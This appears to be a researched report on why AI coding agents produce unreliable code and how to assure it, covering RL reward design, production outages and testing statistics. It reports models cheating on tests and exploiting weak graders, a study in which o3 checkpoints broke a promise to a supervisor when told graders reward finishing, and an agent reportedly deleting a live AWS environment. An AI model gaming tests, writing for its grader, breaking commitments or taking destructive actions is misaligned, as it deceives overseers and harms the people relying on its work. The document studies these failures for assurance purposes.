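An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature scores 0. After training, the model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger features.

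Before this training, the model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task, requirement 18 of 20 was to make two functions methods of a particular object. The original model wrote both functions but put them outside the object, and 16 of 137 tests failed. In another task, the specification required a feature to work for named and anonymous functions. The model supported only anonymous functions, then tested only those.

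The trained model got both tasks right, but Mehta and colleagues chose their examples from tasks it solved only after training, so these can't show how often it still drops requirements. The benchmark gains are better evidence that RL with thorough tests can make code more complete. This counts against the broad claim that RL itself makes code less reliable.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used a stricter coding reward, given only when every hidden test passed. The model's score rose from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2 but did not improve on SWE-bench Verified. The original model had often left out a requirement or run checks that missed its errors.

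In the same study, Mehta and Chen trained two versions of the model on tasks other than coding. One was trained to use workplace software, and its reward fell to zero or below if it changed something it was supposed to leave alone. The other was trained to answer questions about documents, without that penalty. After training, both versions completed more tasks on AutomationBench, which tests office work. But the share of tasks with a broken rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5% for the version trained with the penalty, and rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for the other. The versions also had different training tasks, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the idea that a model can become more successful and less careful if its reward covers only success.

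Penalties may also fail to generalise. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-4-mini, with an outside service that silently returned wrong data. RL with a penalty for false results cut wrong answers from 100% to 0% on the fault the model had seen in training. On faults it had not seen, wrong answers fell from 73.3% to 28.7% when the model always chose its most likely output, but only from 72.8% to 59.4% when the researchers allowed some randomness. When the service gave the same wrong answer to every query, the trained model was still wrong every time.

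### Rewarding an open admission

A grader can also give partial credit for admitting failure. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* with a method called GracefulRL. A success earns 1, a fallback earns *c* (a number between 0 and 1), and an error earns 0. A "fallback" here is an open admission or a safe stop, such as answering "I don't know", unlike the silent fallbacks that hide errors in code.

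With this reward, attempting an answer is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above *c*. Setting *c* at 0.8 therefore has the same effect on the decision as a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer.

Ordinary RL methods had trouble learning this rule. In a maze task, the model could try to reach a goal or walk to an easy safe square. When the safe square paid 0.3 or more, the model soon went there every time. It then had no successes left to learn from, so training couldn't bring it back. GracefulRL instead maximises:

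> (1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so a model that never succeeds scores very badly even if it never makes an error. The scoring therefore still favors attempting the task.

In a mathematics experiment, Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution and specified the level in each prompt. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the model's error rate was 79.1% at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model always gave an answer at the boldest setting, it was right 20.9% of the time. At the most cautious setting, it would then have answered about 27% of the problems and got two thirds of those right.

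In Minesweeper, giving credit for stopping safely cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised success from 67.4% to 77.4%. Without that credit, errors became more common late in the game. The derivation predicts this, because a player who is unlikely to finish has nothing to lose by guessing.

These results show that a reward can make open admissions more common without much loss of success. But the language models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and Arora and colleagues state that they did not test coding agents. A coding version of the experiment would also need a grader that can distinguish justified refusals from unnecessary ones.

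### Whether models write for the grader

RL could encourage hidden errors directly, by rewarding code that contains them. It could also teach a model to write whatever it predicts a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for the second effect in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run without safety training.

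The researchers trained two copies of the model from each stage on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader over the users. They repeated this with company leadership and an invented EU law in place of the users.

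The three styles covered how code handles errors (catching exceptions and returning a fallback value, or stopping at once), which quotation marks it uses and how it builds lists. Averaged over these styles and 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages of o3 favored the grader's style more strongly than earlier ones. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. At a late stage, the model broke the promise 87% of the time after seeing documents describing a grader that rewards finishing, which was close to its rate before seeing any of the documents. After seeing documents describing a grader that rewards honesty, it broke the promise 9% of the time. At an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%.

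This is causal evidence that changing what a model has learned about graders can change the code it writes. It doesn't show that real graders favour swallowed exceptions, or that models normally expect them to. The o3 averages also don't isolate error handling. The evidence of growth comes from a single RL run, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also caution that the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

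### Exploiting weak tests

Models also get past graders without solving the task. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model can handle tasks of an estimated 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating attempts.

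The same behaviour appears during training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents took shortcuts in roughly 2% to 20% of cases before its developers added defences. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems, leading models tend to find an existing answer instead of working one out. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so modern training does not inevitably lead to exploitation.

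*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure. It gave agents tests of individual features and held back tests that combine those features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The paper treats the gap as a measure of exploitation, but an honest programmer who overlooked how two features interact would also produce a gap.

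### Imitation of public code

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text, including large amounts of public code. People have long written empty exception handlers, so a model that predicts human code well will sometimes write them too. Tutorials may make this worse, since they often keep error handling short to avoid distracting from the lesson.

Some evidence is consistent with models imitating human code. The three languages in AIRA's matched comparison rank in the same order for AI and human code, although this may also be because the scanner is stricter about some languages. Agents also use log messages much as people do in the same project.

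Imitation alone doesn't explain why AI code would have more broad handlers than human code, unless the model learned from worse code than the human code in the comparison. The before-and-after experiment that Parris proposes would also help test this explanation. If a model swallowed exceptions just as often before RL and human feedback as after, imitation would be the better explanation.

### Missing context

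An agent can't use a function or error type that it has no information about. In an example from *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), a model had to make a method raise a particular error when a web request failed. It interpreted the requirement correctly, putting the check in the right place and choosing the right error. It lacked only facts about the codebase, but without them it used three names that the project doesn't define, so the code didn't compile.

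Missing knowledge may also explain why models rewrite code that already exists. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes an issue that required pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to store its data in the standard place. The model's patch hard-coded folder paths, which failed on other operating systems. The human fix called an existing utility in a single line. In another case, an agent's editing command reported success without changing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had edited the file.

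But more context is not a complete remedy. In the RepoReuse experiment, agents often rewrote functions that they had just read.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A short addition to the prompt is sometimes enough to make a model account for errors. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short programs. On programs that raise an exception, GPT-5.2 was right about 15% of the time with the original prompt, which didn't mention exceptions, and about 81% of the time with a prompt that added an instruction to consider them and one example. The model could recognise most of the errors but had not treated them as part of the task. However, the test didn't involve writing code, and the example may have helped as much as the instruction.

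Other requirements can't be recovered from the input. Suppose two companies send a model the same request and codebase, but only one counts chargebacks towards the refund limit. If the model doesn't ask which rule applies and writes the first company's rule with probability *p*, it can be right for the second at most 1 − *p* of the time. Its average success rate across the two therefore can't exceed 50%, however capable it is.

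Unstated requirements can't explain all the omissions, because Kimi K2.7 Code dropped a requirement that was explicit and numbered.

### Which explanation fits which failure

| Failure | Best-supported explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a stated requirement | Training did not reward completeness enough | Two before-and-after experiments, both by a company that builds training tasks |
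| Missing an unstated requirement | The request left it out | Certain where the input can't settle the rule; otherwise one indirect prompt experiment |
| Hiding an error | Rewards, imitation or both | Correlation in real code; experiments mostly on other tasks |
| Duplicating logic | Missing context, plus a failure to use code already read | Experiments on artificial tasks |
| Leaving code unused | Tests give no reason to remove it | Inference only |

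Duplicated logic and unused functions rarely make a test fail, so training on tests alone does little to discourage them. A grader would also have to examine the code itself, for instance for new functions that are never called or that repeat existing ones.

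## Evidence from production: incidents and surveys

Experiments and repository studies follow code up to a merge or a later bug fix. A business also needs to know how often AI-written code fails once customers depend on it. The public evidence is mostly surveys sponsored by software vendors and incidents whose causes are disputed, and none of it gives a failure rate.

### Surveys of engineering leaders

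The most relevant survey questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran it in July and August 2026 for Undo, a debugging company. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of respondents said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers the same survey, so the two articles are a single piece of evidence.

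The leaders also reported that their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Without figures from before AI, these don't show that debugging has increased, and engineers would spend less time producing code anyway if agents write much of it. In the same survey, 79% said releases were no faster than before AI, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. The wrong diagnoses cast some doubt on the 81% figure, because leaders need correct diagnoses to know which outages to blame on AI.

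Three other vendors have published similar surveys: Qodo, New Relic (*The 2026 State of AI Coding Report*, 2026) and Lightrun (*The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026*, 2026).

| Sponsor | What it sells | Respondents | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders | 81% had an incident linked to AI coding tools |
| Qodo | AI code review | 500 US engineers and leaders | High confidence in AI output, but also a high incident rate |
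| New Relic | Monitoring software | Technology leaders | 78% report more incidents with AI-generated code |
| Lightrun | Tools for inspecting running software | 200 operations leaders | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |

All four sponsors sell something that would help with the problem their survey found. This may have influenced the questions and which figures they publicised, though it doesn't make the answers false.

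The figures also become more alarming as people repeat them. Lightrun's 43% is the share of AI-generated code that still needs manual debugging in production after passing quality checks. DevX's *Survey Finds High Failure Rate for AI Code*, apparently about the same survey, reports that 43% of AI-generated code fails in production. Code that needs debugging hasn't necessarily failed, since an engineer may be investigating why a live service is slow.

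### Why respondents' attributions are weak evidence

A high share of companies with an AI-linked incident is compatible with AI-written code being no worse than human code. Suppose agents write half of a company's changes, which is close to what developers estimated in the JetBrains survey. Suppose also that these changes fail exactly as often as human ones, and that each incident comes from one change. The chance that at least one of *n* incidents involves an agent's change is then:

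> 1 − 0.5ⁿ

This is 75% for a company with two incidents in six months and 88% for one with three. Undo's 81% is therefore about what we would expect from companies with two or three incidents each, even if AI had no effect on reliability.

The same figure could arise even if AI-written code were safer than human-written code. If agents made half of all changes, and their changes were half as likely to fail as human ones, they would be involved in a third of incidents. A company with four incidents would then have an 80% chance (1 − (2/3)⁴) of at least one involving an agent's change. Large companies with complex systems may well have more than four incidents.

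New Relic's 78% has a related weakness, because the number of incidents depends on how many changes a company ships. If each change is as risky as before, shipping 50% more changes will cause about 50% more incidents.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by "linked", and Stokel-Walker's article doesn't give the exact question. A leader could reasonably apply the word to an outage in which a model wrote the faulty line, an agent had too much access, nobody read the change, or an engineer followed bad advice from a chatbot. Only the first is direct evidence about the code, and the best-known incidents at Amazon seem to be of the other kinds.

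### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lasted about 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" (quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

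Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

These accounts can both be true. Excessive permissions would explain why the deletion was possible, but not why an agent would delete a live environment. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't address whether Kiro deleted anything. It does mention that it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that one person could previously have approved such a change alone. In both accounts, the trouble came from an action on a live system, and neither side has described a fault in code that Kiro wrote.

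The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records the allegation and Amazon's denial. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, also mentions the denial but classifies the event as an AI malfunction. A researcher who compiled incident statistics by counting OECD entries would therefore treat a disputed cause as settled.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report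 that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have. Amazon didn't say which incident this was. It had earlier blamed the six-hour outage on "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026), which could mean a fault in the code, a mistake in installing it (as at Knight Capital), or both.

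The briefing note and Amazon's reply could both be true, because "AI-assisted" covers more than "AI-written". An engineer who asks a model which setting to change, then changes it by hand, has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. But the accounts of code review conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, while Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

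Amazon also says it has not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has published no data that would let outsiders check this.

### Two outages that operators explained without AI

Some large outages come from exactly the kind of missed edge case that researchers find in AI-written code, without any sign that AI was involved. In October 2025, a fault in the AWS database service DynamoDB disrupted many other services in Northern Virginia for over 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations happen:

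1. One program regularly wrote plans for directing customers to the database's network addresses. Three copies of a second program applied these plans independently.
2. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays.
3. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
4. The delayed copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted that plan because of its age, which removed every address for the service.

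Two simultaneous refund requests could cause the same kind of fault in the refund function. AWS attributes the disruption to a latent defect in its automation and does not mention AI or identify who wrote the code. Finding this kind of fault in code is therefore not enough to conclude that AI wrote it.

Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 also began with a hidden fault. It affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The company's preliminary report, as summarised in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), traces the fault to a fix installed in July on the servers that direct traffic to its email and other services. The fix made newer servers with many processor cores lock up under heavy load. Microsoft had tested it on hardware with fewer cores, so the fault went unnoticed for more than three months.

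On the day of the outage, an unrelated problem had already disabled nearly 14% of server capacity, and a routine switch had added traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service. When servers began to lock up, an automatic system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours.

Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with AI or a cyberattack, according to Talk Fuse's *Microsoft restores services after global outage, rules out AI or cyber activity* (2026). No evidence contradicts that statement, but it doesn't establish whether AI was used to write the July fix. A company can truthfully say that no agent caused an outage even if a programmer had used a model to write the faulty line months earlier.

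The table separates the possible causes in the four cases.

| Incident | Faulty code | Permissions | Review or testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | None reported | Misconfigured role | Peer review became mandatory afterwards | An agent reportedly deleted a live environment |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Amazon denies any AI-written code was involved | One user error spread too far | Disputed | Amazon blamed a code deployment for the longest outage |
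| DynamoDB, October 2025 | Race condition, author not stated | Not a reported cause | The fault had gone undetected | Not a reported cause |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | July fix; Microsoft rules out AI as the cause | Not a reported cause | Test hardware had fewer cores | The faulty fix was already widespread |

None of the four incidents is a confirmed case of AI-written code failing in production. That is weak reassurance, because operators rarely say whether AI wrote the faulty code, and these are only a few prominent cases.

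### Data that would allow a real estimate

A useful estimate would start from a simple ratio, calculated separately for AI-written and human-written changes:

> failure rate = changes that caused an incident / all changes

A company would have to record whether AI, a person or both wrote each change, and trace each incident to the change that caused it. It would also have to compare changes of similar size and risk. The invented figures below show why.

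| Risk of the change | Agents' changes | Of which failed | Human changes | Of which failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 18 (0.2%) | 5,000 | 5 (0.1%) |
| High | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 5,000 | 50 (1.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 38 (0.38%) | 10,000 | 55 (0.55%) |

Agents' changes fail twice as often as human ones at each level of risk, but look safer overall because agents mostly get low-risk work. Differences in size can instead make agents look worse. If agents make larger changes, each change will have more places to fail, even if the code is equally good line for line.

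The comparison would also need a lot of data. If 0.5% of human changes cause an incident, a company would need about 15,600 changes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate 1.5 times as high, at the usual 5% significance level. The company would also have to follow the changes for long enough, since a study that stopped after 30 days would have counted Microsoft's July fix as a success. Ideally, investigators would identify the faulty change before learning who or what wrote it. An agent's actions on live systems, such as deleting an environment, would need a separate count.

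Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring failures per change inside companies. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers. Under high AI adoption, monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If both covered the same incidents and pull requests, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about 54%, yet Faros reports a 16.2% rise in the merge rate. If incidents rose 57.9% and merged pull requests rose 16.2%, incidents per pull request would rise only about 36%. Faros may have averaged each measure across companies separately, which can produce such a mismatch. More importantly, comparing levels of AI adoption doesn't show whether the AI-written changes were the ones that failed. Companies that adopt AI quickly may also hurry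 reviews or record incidents more thoroughly.

A survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, similarly linked AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. This is more informative than a count of companies that had an incident, but it still relies on self-reports and doesn't separate AI-written changes from human-written ones.

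The GitHub studies do separate AI-written changes from human ones, but their results conflict. Barnett found that agents' merged changes needed later fixes more often than human ones, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no more bugs in agents' changes than in human ones. Neither result gives an outage rate, because most bugs never cause an outage and most open-source projects don't publish records of failures in the businesses that use them. Large operators are better placed to measure outage rates. Amazon, for example, already reviews its incidents through a process called Correction of Error, and could compare failure rates if it also recorded which changes AI had written.

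## What assurance requires when AI writes the code

The evidence from production doesn't provide a failure rate that a company could apply to its own refund system, so whoever approves a change has to judge that change individually. An assurance case is one way to organise the judgement, using a claim about the software, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two.

### An assurance case for the refund function

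Suppose a team claims that the refunds on one payment never total more than the amount captured. It offers 200 passing tests as evidence and argues that some would have failed if the code could overpay. That argument is wrong if each test makes only one refund, because all 200 will then pass on the faulty `refund` function, even though the test results are genuine.

A better case divides the claim into parts that specific evidence can settle:

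- Each new refund is no larger than the amount captured less all earlier refunds. A formal proof can show this, and a test with several refunds can give some evidence for it.
- The total of earlier refunds is complete, even after a ledger failure. The team has to make the ledger fail and look at the result.
- Two requests that arrive together can't both use the same balance. This needs a test with simultaneous requests, or a database rule that makes one of them wait.
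- No other code pays refunds. The team has to find every place that calls `gateway.pay_out`.

The last part is easy to overlook, because `refund` can be perfectly correct while a cancellation feature pays the same customer by another route.

More evidence can increase confidence in a claim about reliability, but it rarely removes all doubt, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out. The remaining doubt can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose the team is 99% sure that at most one refund in a million goes wrong. If it knows nothing about the other 1%, the chance that the next refund goes wrong could be as high as:

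> 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The real chance is probably much lower, since someone would have noticed a function that always fails. Still, the team may gain more by looking for a flaw in its argument than by running another million tests.

### What existing rules require

Aircraft software usually follows the DO-178C standard, which the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts as one way to meet its rules. In its guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA expects a developer who uses the standard to satisfy every objective for the software's level, which depends on how serious a failure would be.

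Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They then run the tests to find code that never executed. LDRA and Rapita Systems, which both sell testing tools, say the team may then need to add a test, write a missing requirement or remove dead code. The team may also find that it deactivated the code on purpose.

This process would catch the swallowed exception in `refund`. The line that discards the error runs only if the ledger fails, so the team would have to write a test in which the ledger fails. The code would fail that test because the specification allows the function to report success only after writing to the ledger. By contrast, the tests in Dipongkor and colleagues' study missed most exception-handling lines.

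Tracing requirements also prevents a bad repair. No test that calls only `refund` would run `refundable_balance`, so a team that looked only at coverage might delete it. Tracing `refundable_balance` to the refund limit would show that `refund` should call it.

Coverage alone is weaker evidence. At the most critical level, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The decision in `refund` is `amount <= 0 or amount > payment.captured`. For a captured payment of 100.00, requests for 0, 60.00 and 100.01 meet this requirement, and the faulty code handles each correctly when it is the only request. The team would have full coverage of the decision without testing a second refund.

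Regulators also consider the tools developers use. According to EASA, DO-178C has five levels of tool qualification, based on how developers use a tool and how it could affect their work. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, similarly covers whether a tool could introduce or miss an error and how likely somebody is to catch it.

A coding agent would be hard to qualify, because the same request can produce different code on different days and vendors replace their models every few months. It is simpler to trust none of its output until something else has checked it. The same caution applies to an AI reviewer, because if its approval replaces a person's, nobody is left to catch its mistakes.

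Most business software has no equivalent of DO-178C, but finance has some of the same requirements. The detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, published on EUR-Lex, require financial firms to review source code with static and dynamic testing. Where feasible, firms must also test suppliers' code and open-source code before using it in production. The requirements also apply, in proportion to the risk, to systems that staff build outside the IT department, so they would cover a payment tool that a firm's accountant has an AI agent build.

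For every software change, firms must also have a plan for undoing it if it goes wrong, and must keep the people who approve it independent of those who request and implement it. These articles predate the widespread use of coding agents, and it isn't obvious how independence applies when an agent implements the change. If the developer who wrote the prompt also approves the result, the same person has requested and approved the change, which the rule is meant to prevent.

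In open-source projects, the developer who ran the agent is often the only person who examines its code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that this was true of 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. However, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the human rate.

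Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that person counts as the author. For a payment system, it seems right to count that person as the author, because someone who has misunderstood the refund rule will probably accept code with the same misunderstanding.

### How much testing can establish

Suppose each request has a probability *p* of failing, and a team runs *n* independent tests that represent real use. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* for which this chance drops to 5%:

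> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 300 tests all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the team needs three million tests without a failure.

Life-critical aircraft software cannot practically be tested for long enough to measure its reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing until the first failure would take an expected 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

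Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that applies to much business software. If a system receives inputs slowly but can process tests quickly, testers can compress years of use into a short time. At 0.1 seconds per test, testing to the same aircraft target would take only 1.32 years for a system that handles one input a day. Three million refund tests at that speed would take about three and a half days on one computer.

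So computing time is rarely the obstacle for a refund function. A bigger problem is making the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this a condition of any prediction from test results. Suppose a team runs three million tests, each with a single refund on a new payment, and all of them pass. The team concludes that fewer than one request in a million fails. If the function fails when a second refund exceeds the limit, and one real request in 500 is of this kind, the true failure rate is 2,000 times as high.

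Nobody can read all three million answers, so the team also needs a program that checks each one against the correct answer. If an agent writes both this program and the code, it may make the same mistake in both.

The result applies only to the version the team tested, because any later fix could introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to how much a bad fix could reduce reliability. If an agent changes the refund code five times a day, the team has to repeat the tests each time or show that the change can't affect refunds. In aviation, developers use a change impact analysis to work out what a modification affects and what they must check again.

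A period of trouble-free running gives less reassurance than people tend to expect. For an observer who starts with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini derive this chance that a program which has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will run for a further time *t*:

> *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one month without a failure, the chance of a second clean month is 50%, and the chance of a further clean year is 1/13, or about 8%.

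They apply similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An agent with 20 good changes behind it would have about a 95% chance of getting the next one right, and it would need 998 in a row to reach 99.9%. These estimates assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones, which may be false if the vendor has updated the model or the task is in an unfamiliar part of the system.

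*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. This difficulty is no reason to avoid measuring reliability where it is possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk when they could have measured reliability. A refund function with a fast test system seems a good candidate for such measurement.

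### Mistakes that code and tests share

Two checks are much more reliable than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of mishandling repeated requests and its tests have a 10% chance of missing the fault. If these failures are independent, a faulty version gets through only 1% of the time.

A 1986 experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately from one specification would fail independently. If they did, a system could run three versions and use the majority result.

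Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

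One of the shared faults was a missed edge case. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and some measured the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, that angle is 180 degrees when the point is between the other two and zero when it is at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The specification didn't cause the mistake, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

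Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from a single small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments have since confirmed the main finding.

Littlewood and Strigini explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and all programmers are more likely to mishandle them. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programmers each have an even chance of mishandling any hard input. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If the failures were independent, they would coincide on 0.0025% of inputs, but the two programs fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times as often.

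*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) observes that people are now trying the method with language models because generating several versions of a program has become cheap. But the 27 students at least had different educations and experience. When one model writes both the code and its tests in the same session, a single misreading can affect both. If an agent misreads the refund limit as applying to each refund separately, it will probably test that 100.00 succeeds and 100.01 fails, and its faulty code will pass. Kimi K2.7 Code made this kind of mistake when it supported only anonymous functions and then tested only those.

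In the earlier example with two 10% chances, a faulty version gets through 1% of the time. If the same misreading causes both the fault and the gap in the tests, so that the tests miss the fault 80% of the time when the code contains it, a faulty version gets through 8% of the time.

A team can reduce the overlap by having someone else write the tests from the specification, without seeing the code. Using a different model may help too, but models learn from much of the same public code, and an ambiguous specification can mislead all of them. A check based on different information is better still. For example, the company could compare its ledger every night with the payment gateway's record of the money it sent, which would reveal an unrecorded refund even if the agent's code and tests were both wrong.

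### Putting the refund function through the checks

Each of the following checks finds some of the faults in `refund`, and none finds them all.

A property-based test states a rule and has a tool generate inputs that might break it. This one, for the Python library Hypothesis, tests the refund limit with a fake gateway:

```python
from decimal import Decimal
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

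amounts = st.decimals(min_value="0.01", max_value="100.00", places=2)
request_ids = st.sampled_from(["a", "b", "c"])

@given(st.lists(st.tuples(amounts, request_ids)))
def test_refund_limit(requests):
    payment = new_payment(captured=Decimal("100.00"))
    for amount, request_id in requests:
        try:
            refund(payment, amount, request_id)
        except ValueError:
            pass  # the function may refuse a refund
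    assert gateway.total_paid(payment.id) <= payment.captured
```

The library would soon find a failing sequence, such as 100.00 followed by 0.01. The tester doesn't need to think of testing a second refund, but still has to state the rule correctly. The tester also needs a rule that valid refunds succeed, because a function that refused every request would pass this test. Another rule, that each request identifier leads to at most one payment, would expose the double refund. This check works only if identifiers repeat, so the test draws them from a list of three.

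Fault injection means making a component fail on purpose. For example, a test with the fake ledger, which always raises an error, would expose the false "ok" from `refund`.

The technique is also useful on the repaired version, which reserves the amount in the ledger, pays, and then marks the entry complete. Each of these three steps can fail before it does anything, or succeed and lose its reply, so there are six cases to test. The ledger shows an open reservation both when the gateway fails before paying and when it pays but its reply is lost. If a retry finds the reservation and does not pay, it prevents a double payment in the second case, but in the first the customer never gets the money. The retry has to check the request's status with the gateway, or send the request again with the same idempotency key.

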